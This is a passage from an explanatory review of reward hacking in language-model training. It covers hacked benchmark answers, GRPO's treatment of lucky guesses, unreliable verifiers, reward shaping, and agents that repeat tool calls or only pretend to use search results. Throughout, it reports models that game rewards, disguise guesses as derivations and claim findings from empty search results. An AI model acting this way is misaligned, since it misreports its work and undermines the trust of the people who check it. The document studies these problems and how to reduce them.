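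Newer versions mostly guess less. On a fixed set of 289 hard problems, the share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the Claude Opus family it fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 20.4% for version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for version 4.8, which was also less accurate than its predecessor. The reversal appeared with every judge that Ren and colleagues tried. The figures for each family come from a single judge outside that family, and the judges differ in strictness, so the figures are comparable only within a family. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study are older than the ones Gray Swan tested in December.

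The form of the answer may matter as much as the problem's difficulty. Hack rates ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems that ask for a formula, to 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where many answers are numbers. A model can search through whole numbers more easily than through formulas. Ren and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, but the subject may also explain some of the difference, since models hacked less in physics generally.

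### Are these rates lower bounds?

The panel agreed with the expert's label on 75.4% of the 293 solutions in the comparison. A panel that called every solution clean would have agreed on 64.8%. The panel missed 40 of the 103 hacks that experts had confirmed (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%). Because the missed hacks outnumbered the false flags, Ren and colleagues call all their hack rates conservative lower bounds.

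The error rates alone don't justify that. There were more misses than false alarms partly because 35% of the sample consisted of hacks. If the true share of hacks is p, a panel with these error rates will flag a share

f = 0.61p + 0.17(1 − p),

which is smaller than p only if p is above about 30%. If half of all solutions were hacked, the panel would report 39%. But if only 10% were hacked, it would report 21%, more than twice the true rate. The error rates must also vary with the material, because a panel that wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions could not have flagged only 2.2% on the easy problems.

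A second calculation supports their claim better. The sample deliberately included extra solutions that an early version of the judge had flagged. Experts had labeled both flagged and unflagged solutions, so Ren and colleagues estimated the share of hacks in each group and combined the groups in their natural proportions. For the three models whose solutions the experts had read, this raised the estimated rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

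The judge therefore probably undercounted for those models on hard problems, although the calculation applies to the early single judge, not the final panel. The calculation also doesn't cover the share of correct answers that were hacked, so the range from 8.2% to 44.1% is better read as a set of estimates that could be too high or too low. It is also unknown how much two experts would agree about the same solution, because only one expert assessed each.

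### What happens when the prompt forbids guessing

Ren and colleagues also tried to discourage shortcuts with instructions. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of hard problems, 1,008 attempts in all, with the standard prompt and with four stricter ones. Under the strictest prompt, the model had to name its method in advance, use only that method, and mark each key step as derived or guessed. If any key step was a guess, it had to write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" instead of an answer.

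| Result | Standard prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Derived accuracy | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Hacked solutions | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Abstentions | 0.0% | 22.5% |

Derived accuracy fell slightly when guessing was no longer possible. It should have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they guessed, so the drop suggests that most of the guesses were on problems the models could not solve.

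However, 3.4 of the 8.2 points of accuracy that the strict prompt removed came from answers the panel considered properly derived. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for nearly all of that loss. Its derived accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while the other two models lost about a point or less. A milder prompt, which explained how grading would work and allowed systematic enumeration where a problem called for it, reduced hacked solutions to 12.6% and left derived accuracy at 35.1%.

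On competition mathematics, a prompt that required models to prove that their answer was the only possible one raised derived accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. Models evidently guess at some problems they could have solved.

The panel and the prompts use the same distinctions between derivation and guessing, so a model that has read the rules may write up a guess to look more like a derivation. If so, the remaining 6.9% is an underestimate. Ren and colleagues let the model abstain partly because of this, since a model without that option has more reason to disguise a shortcut.

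### Other measurements

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports a far higher rate among small models. Two AI judges independently read 239 correct solutions to AIME problems. They agreed on 228, and a closer review settled the other 11. In 231 of the solutions (96.7%), the answer depended on a faulty step.

The choice of problems explains much of this. Deng compared four models and looked only at problems that at least one of them had failed to solve in 4,096 attempts. Many of the correct answers were rare events. Random guesses at an AIME answer would be right about four times in 4,096, and the best model was right six times on one number-theory problem.

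One of those six solutions reached the correct answer only because of an arithmetic error. The model relied on a false rule about cubes, added up 27 numbers as if they were evenly spaced, and multiplied 27 by 545 to get 14,735. The problem asked for the last three digits, and 735 was correct. But 27 × 545 is 14,715, so without the multiplication error the model would have answered 715 and earned no reward.

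Stronger models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning less often, though the rate still depends on the choice of problems. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. On these, between 14% (GPT-5) and 48% (o4-mini) of the larger models' correct answers also had unsound reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 AI-written proofs graded by people. On its problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be valid, and o3 lost almost 30%. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) had very poor reasoning.

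*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with the Alibaba study. It examines 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists read most of the solutions, AI models read all of them, and the lead author resolved disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. The other errors were in side remarks, in passages that the model later corrected, or in calculations that could be somewhat wrong without changing the answer.

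One of the two failures was on a question about how a mute affects a violin. Part of the question asked whether a resonance frequency would go up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude would fall, but amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The answer was still correct, because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

Two out of 154 is 1.3%, while Ren and colleagues classed 5.2% of correct physics answers as hacks in their experiment with prompts, which used two of the same models. The rates differ largely because the studies used different definitions. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false statements as errors and accepted plausible but unsupported claims, so their criteria allow a correct formula recalled from memory, which is the most common kind of physics hack in Ren and colleagues' study.

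Both teams also found mistakes in the benchmarks. Ren and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the problems they sampled were defective, and Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer wrong or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. On such questions, a model can lose credit for a sound derivation or earn full marks by happening to produce the faulty reference answer.

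## Does training on final answers teach models to guess?

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a correct guess the same reward as a correct derivation. Training therefore reinforces any habit that makes a right answer more likely, including guessing well, though it doesn't consistently reinforce pure luck. Researchers disagree about how much models learn to guess in practice, and some have found that the same training improves reasoning.

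### How GRPO treats one lucky answer

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The further an advantage is from zero, the harder training pushes the rollout's probability up or down.

Suppose one of 16 rollouts is right by luck and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the lucky rollout has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has −0.26. If half the rollouts are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1.

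| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a lone success gets a large positive advantage. This is useful when the success is genuine, because it may be the only good example the model has produced. But a lucky guess gets the same advantage, so training makes its invalid steps more probable along with its answer.

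Lucky answers are much more common on tasks with few possible answers. If a model guesses at random on a four-option question, a group of 16 attempts will contain four right answers on average, and at least one 99% of the time. On an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers, only 1.6% of groups would contain a lucky answer.

### Why luck averages out and strategy does not

A model that can't solve a set of four-option questions might start some answers with an equation and others with a description of the problem, but always pick an option at random. Both openings would lead to the right answer a quarter of the time. The equation may happen to do better in one group and the description in the next, so the training updates favoring each opening cancel out over many questions.

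Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derived a formula that makes this precise. They developed it for sound reasoning, but it works for any habit. If a habit appears in a share f of the rollouts for a problem, and the group is large, its average advantage is

(1 − f)(a − b) / σ

where a is the success rate of rollouts with the habit, b is the success rate of those without it, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the habit makes no difference to success, a equals b and the average advantage is zero.

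Under this formula, training favors answering over abstaining. An abstention never matches the reference answer, so a guess with any chance of being right does better on average. If half the rollouts abstain and half guess at random among four options, the guesses have an average advantage of +0.38 and the abstentions have −0.38.

Training can also favor a heuristic that beats chance. Suppose option C is right on 40% of an exam's questions, and half the rollouts always pick C while the other half pick at random. The rollouts that always pick C have an advantage of about +0.77 when C is right and −0.38 when it is wrong. Their advantage averages +0.08 over the whole exam, which gives a small but consistent push toward always picking C.

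When training repeats a question, a model can eventually learn the answer from lucky guesses without learning a method for finding it. Suppose the correct answer is 204 and the model guesses it in one rollout. The update makes the model slightly more likely to answer 204 the next time the question comes up, and each further reward reinforces that answer.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and predictable verifier errors by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately unreliable verifier. When the verifier accepted wrong answers at random, training slowed, but moderate error rates had little effect on final accuracy.

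The results were very different when the verifier accepted every response that contained a certain word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a reliable verifier, but only 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and still did most sums properly, but getting more of them right no longer earned it more reward. With "python", it learned to write text that looked like a program and its output, and to guess the number in the output, because guesses in that format were always rewarded.

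Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the word would have had under a reliable verifier. A verifier that rewards a common habit can destroy accuracy if the habit is associated with wrong answers, but usually only stops progress if the habit is associated with right ones.

Another experiment used a verifier that accepted roughly correct answers. Within about 50 training steps it accepted almost every answer, so the model had little left to learn from. A version that accepted errors on only one side of the true value let through fewer wrong answers at first but produced worse results, probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training.

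Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies of unreliable verifiers. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. For random errors, they give a factor by which the training signal shrinks:

J = 1 − (share of bad attempts accepted) − (share of good attempts rejected)

If a random guess counts as a bad attempt and the verifier accepts every solved question, J is 0.75 for a four-option question and 0.9 for a ten-option question. By this measure, lucky guesses alone weaken the signal but shouldn't prevent learning.

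Models differ in how many incorrect rewards they can tolerate during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when trained with correct rewards, and 72% when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

### When a shortcut crowds out correct solutions

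A shortcut that works every time earns the same advantage as a correct solution. Both become more common at the expense of rejected attempts, and the shortcut may then start to displace the correct solutions. Moya and colleagues studied when this happens using contextual bandits, simple simulated problems where a policy makes one choice in each situation. They varied the initial hacked share, the share of accepted responses that were wrong when training began.

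| Initial hacked share | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose |
| 0.3 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | Fell from the start |

The reward rose in all three cases. Correctness equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted responses that are right, so it can fall while acceptance rises. If acceptance rises from 40% to 80% but hacking cuts that share from 70% to 30%, correctness drops from 28% to 24%.

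Moya and colleagues identify two causes of growth in the hacked share. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so they tend to gain strength as they become more common. Second, the same parameters produce all the model's responses, so an update that favors correct responses over rejected ones may favor hacks even more, although it can also do the opposite and reverse the growth. The three starting shares are therefore not general thresholds, and a language model might behave differently at each of them.

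The language model that ended with 99.4% of its responses accepted but only 2.2% correct had been prepared on examples that were 30% correct, 30% hacks and 40% rejected. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of the model's responses to test prompts were correct. Checking every accepted response raised this only to 97.2%.

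A much smaller number of hacks can start the process. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models learned from example solutions before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples contained hacking, but two of the models began to hack within 100 training steps, and their true performance collapsed. Wrong answers that earn reward don't always spread, however. In another experiment in the survey, incomplete tests let wrong programs earn reward, but these programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

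### Flawed solutions can help early and hinder later

Ordinary mathematics training has no planted shortcut, but it still rewards many solutions that contain errors. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, tracked these flawed positives during training. They first had an AI model, Qwen3-32B, read solutions with correct final answers from three other models, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. The share was highest on problems that a model rarely got right and much lower on those it usually got right.

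When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems with rewards for final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. Because it gave more correct answers, it was also rewarded more often for flawed reasoning.

When Ding and colleagues treated flawed positives (right answers reached through unsound reasoning) as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher score on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model that can't yet produce sound ones by bringing it closer to right answers, but that rewarding these solutions later makes unreliable reasoning harder to replace.

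Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), is meant to keep the early benefit and avoid the later harm. It needs a model that can find errors quickly during training, and Qwen3-32B was too slow. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, caught 97.9% of flawed solutions in a test, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Such models often flagged trivial issues, such as a fraction that could be simplified.

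Ding and colleagues trained the small model with reinforcement learning, using labels from Qwen3-32B. A model that only has to say whether a solution contains an error can also guess, so they made it identify the faulty step. A correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one −1. If the model correctly called a solution flawed but pointed to the wrong step, it lost part of the reward. For example, naming step 7 of 10 when the error was in step 4 would earn 0.7. The trained model caught 91.4% of flawed solutions, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were in fact flawed. Overall, it performed slightly better than Qwen3-32B.

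FAPO gives a reward of 1 to a sound solution, 0 to a flawed solution with the right answer, and −1 to a wrong answer. Each reward is then compared with the others in its group, so the advantage of a flawed solution changes as the model improves. The table shows the advantages for two possible groups of 16 solutions.

| Group | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 4 flawed, 10 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
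| 10 sound, 4 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Training reinforces flawed solutions while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and discourages flawed solutions once sound ones outnumber wrong answers. The designer doesn't have to choose when this change happens.

Ding and colleagues compared ordinary training with FAPO on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. GPQA-Diamond, the third test in the table, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

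| Test | Score, ordinary training | Score, FAPO | Flawed share, ordinary training | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The scores are stronger evidence than the shares of flawed solutions. Qwen3-32B both supplied the labels for the error-finder and measured those shares, so part of the drop may reflect solutions written in a way that the same model accepts. People also checked 20 solutions with correct final answers per test from each model. The number with flaws fell from 4 to 2 on AIME 2024, from 1 to 0 on AIME 2025 and from 10 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond, but these samples are too small to be conclusive. On GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, even the improved model often reached the right option by unreliable reasoning.

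In the smaller 7B model, a harsher penalty worked better. Ordinary training scored 32.1 and the standard version of FAPO scored 36.8. A version that started penalizing flawed solutions when sound ones were only half as common as wrong answers scored 39.6. Flawed solutions may therefore be worth rewarding only briefly. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for the proportion of steps before its first error, but it learned to write only the steps it was sure of and skip the others.

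A medical model had a similar problem. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions. The reward covered the answer, its format, its length and repeated phrases, but not the medical reasoning. They observed that the model could reach the right letter through illogical or factually wrong arguments. After reinforcement learning, it scored 0.2 to 2.3 points higher than before on three medical benchmarks and 0.4 lower on a fourth. Adly and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning was wrong before or after this training, so it's unclear whether it made faulty reasoning more common.

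### Evidence that the training also improves reasoning

Wen and colleagues use their formula for average advantage to argue that rewarding correct final answers also rewards sound reasoning. They assume only that sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. On that assumption, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning has a negative one.

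Suppose that 20% of rollouts are sound and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 25% of unsound rollouts do. The sound rollouts then have an average advantage of +1.07 and the unsound ones −0.27. An unsound rollout that gets the right answer by luck still receives +1.28, but the unsound average is negative because three others fail for each one that succeeds, and each failure receives −0.78.

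This is a good reason to expect some improvement in reasoning, but it doesn't rule out learning to guess. The argument treats all unsound rollouts as one group, so better guessing can still replace worse guessing within that group. If a model can't produce a sound solution to a problem, training can reinforce only unsound methods. If a shortcut becomes reliable, unsound rollouts succeed nearly as often as sound ones, so sound reasoning has little advantage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a bias from a model's initial training happens to produce right answers.

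Their experiments address an earlier finding by Yue and colleagues, who gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, models that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning matched or beat those that had. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent.

Wen and colleagues object that this measure rewards guessing. With 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem, random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore counted a correct answer only if a small AI model judged the reasoning sound too. Scored this way, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of the same model before RLVR on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the data for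 the model's initial training was collected. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

Wen and colleagues also ran the training themselves and found that the share of correct answers reached through sound reasoning rose from the start. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, that share stayed flat. The two teams used models of different sizes and different AI judges, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

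Flawed reasoning persisted even in the run by Wen and colleagues. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO cannot correct these flaws, because when every rollout in a group reaches the correct answer, every advantage is zero. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of responses with sound reasoning.

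### Why random rewards can raise scores

A model's score can rise after training even if the rewards taught it nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards don't depend on the model's answers, so their average effect on the model should be zero. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way improved little or got worse.

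*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one update. With a typical setting, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never does, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

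This model already tended to reason by writing code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with uninformative rewards raised the share of solutions that used code from about 65% to more than 90%, and accuracy rose with it. The model was good at writing code, whereas in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, writing code had ruined accuracy.

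*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On new problems that it could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The paper also found that the prompt format probably made the model's starting score too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers, arguing that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

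Neither explanation accounts for all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family and calculates that the clipping bias is too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training problems with random tokens. In OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, the effect of random rewards depended strongly on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that the instruction prompts useful behavior the model already has, and that some random updates happen to reinforce it.

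This dispute weakens much of the evidence on both sides. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. A rise in such a model's score on an old benchmark could come from better reasoning, better guessing, memorized answers or a habit that random rewards would also have strengthened. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers compare against a run with random rewards, test on problems newer than the model, and use more than one model family.

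## Why do agents repeat the same actions, and what stops them?

When a verifier rewards only the final answer, a rollout can earn reward at most once. Agents that act in many steps often also receive smaller rewards along the way, such as for passing a checkpoint or calling a suitable tool. These all count toward the return, so an agent that can collect a small reward repeatedly may score higher than one that finishes the task.

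### How a small reward outweighs a large one

Suppose an agent can go around a five-step loop that pays 10 each time, or walk 20 steps to a finish that pays 100 and ends the rollout. The discount factor is 0.99. The endless loop is worth

10 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) = 10 × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 194,

while the finish is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82. The best policy never finishes.

In this example, the reward for finishing would have to exceed 237 to make finishing better than looping, or 530 if the finish were 100 steps away. A time limit doesn't remove the loop. With a limit of 100 steps and no discounting, the best policy circles for 80 steps to earn 160, then walks to the finish to earn another 100. A policy that leaves the loop too late misses the reward for finishing.

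Giving the bonus only once works much better, but the agent still takes a detour. It goes around once to collect the bonus, worth 9.5 after discounting, and then finishes. The five-step delay reduces the value of finishing by only about 4, so the detour is worth taking.

Researchers have known about such loops for decades. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a marked path learned to shuttle back and forth along a straight stretch. The racing boat, which OpenAI described in 2016,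 circled through the same few targets as they reappeared.

### Shaping rewards that cancel around a loop

The bicycle's extra reward was a shaping reward, meant only to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe to add. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher closer to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

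F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting (γ = 1), this is just the change in potential. An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A earns

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. With discounting, the agent leaves one step later, so the minus term counts for less by a factor of γ. The γ in front of Φ(s′) reduces the plus term by the same factor, and the two still cancel. If the first reward has full weight, the shaping rewards over T steps add up to

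γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first situation and s_T the last.

The guarantee follows from this sum. The first term is zero if the potential is zero wherever a rollout ends, and it shrinks to zero if the rollout continues forever with discounting and bounded potentials. In both cases, shaping changes the expected return of every policy from the same start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policies keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks.

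In the loop example, suppose the designer replaces the bonus of 10 with a potential of 10 at the bonus spot and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the spot gives a reward of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and stepping off gives −10. The agent arrives on step 5 and leaves on step 6, so the visit is worth 9.9 × 0.99⁵ − 10 × 0.99⁶ = 0. The loop is worth nothing, the finish is still worth 82, and even a single detour no longer increases the agent's total discounted reward.

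*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the theorem, applies it to a simplified bicycle ride. The bicycle moves along a row of positions, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal makes a forward move worth 2 and a backward move worth −1. Going forward and back then earns 1 each time, and enough repetitions earn more than the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position toward the goal, a forward move still earns 2, but a backward move earns −4. Going forward and back now earns −2, the same as without shaping.

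A rough estimate of the best policy's expected return from each situation can serve as the potential. The exact value would be the most helpful, but a designer who knew it would hardly need to train the agent. One test problem in Klassen's slides is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 roughly estimates the steps needed, so a square eight steps away gets a potential of −10. In a harder version, the agent must collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depends on how many it has, so the description of the situation has to include the flags already collected.

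A similar rule could apply to an agent repairing a program. If the agent received reward every time a failing test passed, it could keep collecting reward by breaking and repairing the same line. If the potential were the number of passing tests, each break would subtract as much reward as the repair had added, apart from discounting.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem ensures only that shaping doesn't change which behavior earns the most main reward, so any faults in that reward remain. The boat's bonuses were part of the game's own score, so adding a well-designed shaping reward would not have stopped the boat from circling. The designer would have had to change the score. Shaping also cannot stop a verifier from accepting lucky guesses.

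Small mistakes in the formula can bring the loop back. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that shaping must use the same discount factor as the return and that the final potential must be zero. If the designer left γ out of F in the loop example, the loop would be worth about 2 instead of 0. If the final potential stayed at 10, an agent that ran out of time on the bonus spot would keep a reward it should have lost on leaving.

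*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the theorem for language-model agents with a limited number of steps, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result. Potential-based shaping has limited use for language models partly because of GRPO. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping changes their returns by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. Shaping can therefore help only if the training algorithm gives separate credit to individual steps, rather than the same advantage to every step in a rollout.

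Finding a potential for an open-ended task is also difficult. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) derives one from a language model's feedback. The paper contrasts this with systems such as Eureka, in which a language model writes code for a detailed reward function. That code can take any form, so a mistake in it can change which policy is best. A mistake in the potential can slow learning but doesn't change the best policy.

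Most step rewards for language-model agents are not potential-based. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Tool calls that cost nothing

An agent may repeat actions because its reward doesn't penalize repetition. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen-2.5-7B learned to answer chemistry questions with software tools. One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the tool calls in a reference solution that the model also made, so an extra call could raise the reward but never lower it.

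After 100 training steps, the model averaged 18.33 calls per question, although the reference solutions needed only 3.15. About half the calls repeated a tool it had already used. Recall was 98%, but in 97% of rollouts the model used up its call budget without giving an answer.

The remedy was to add precision to the reward, meaning the share of the model's calls that belonged to the reference solution. A model that makes all three necessary calls and 15 unnecessary ones has perfect recall but only 17% precision. When the reward combined precision and recall, the average number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the reference, and the model always finished. This remedy requires a list of the right calls, which designers rarely have for open-ended work.

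A cap limits the reward for repetition without such a list. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 1 for success and −1 for failure, plus 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1. A failed rollout with ten or more calls therefore earns 0 from these two rewards, while a success with no calls earns 1. The cap prevents endless calling from outweighing success, but the first ten calls still earn reward whether or not they help. An agent that solves a task in three calls can earn another 0.7 by adding seven unnecessary ones.

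### Rerunning a command to satisfy a judge

Repetition can also look like diligence. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software and use a command line. Their system divides each rollout into stages, such as finding the cause of a bug and testing the repair, and rewards the agent for meeting each stage's requirements. Programs check some requirements, and a language model judges the rest.

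A task might require the agent to try a fix, test it, and repeat. The agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing the code, because each run looks like another attempt.

Wang and colleagues responded by adding a second set of checks that can only lower the reward. Programs examine every tool call for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A flagged call gets a reward of −1 or lower, even in a successful rollout where the stage passes and the step would otherwise earn 1.5. Unflagged calls earn nothing extra, so the agent can't increase its reward by making more of them.

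Training Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 steps with these penalties raised the share of problems it solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 44.0% to 56.0%. Training without them raised it to 49.4%, less than half the gain. The model trained without penalties also issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with them. The extra commands included some that only printed text or reread the same material.

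With the penalties in place, such behavior almost disappeared, but that result covers only the patterns on the researchers' list. An agent might find another pattern that none of the programs detects. The researchers also limited the stage rewards. A stage reward counts for at most half as much as the final result, and it applies only when none of the rollouts for a task succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise, the agent learns only from the final result.

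### Paying for steps only when the result is right

A step reward can also depend on success. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check facts. The model earns 1 for a correct verdict and, only in that case, up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools.

When Hu and colleagues removed that condition, the model could earn reward for searching even when its verdict was wrong, and it searched excessively in both training and later tests. When they removed the tool reward entirely, the model mostly stopped searching and judged the answers directly, and its accuracy fell. Doubling the weight of the conditional tool reward made no significant difference, so the condition mattered more than the size of the reward.

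The condition is less effective when the answer is easy to guess. Without it, a suitable search adds 0.5 to the model's reward even if the model doesn't use the result. With two options, a random guess is right half the time, so the condition only reduces the average gain to 0.25. If there were 1,000 equally likely answers, it would reduce the average gain to 0.0005.

### Searching for show

A model can also search, ignore the results and answer from memory or by guessing. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". It can occur even when the reward covers only the response's format and the answer's correctness, since neither shows whether the model used what it found.

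Ma and colleagues retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with access to four kinds of search tool. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns titles and short extracts, and only 3.2% to the browser, which reads whole pages. Heavy use of one tool doesn't prove that the searches were for show, since that tool might have been enough. In a more direct test, they replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". The agent still wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. They report that this happened consistently but give no rate.

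The method Proof-of-Use gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each search, the model must state whether the results helped and, if so, cite the passages it used. A valid, consistent citation scores 1 and an invalid one scores −1. The reward is the average score over all steps, so extra searches don't add to it as they would to a sum.

A model could learn to cite passages it never used, so training also includes a test with altered evidence. If the model called the results helpful, the system replaces the cited passages with irrelevant text and measures how much the model's probability of calling the results helpful falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 would earn a reward of 0.7. If the model called the results unhelpful, the system inserts a passage that seems relevant and rewards a rise in that probability. A separate judge checks whether the cited evidence supports the final answer.

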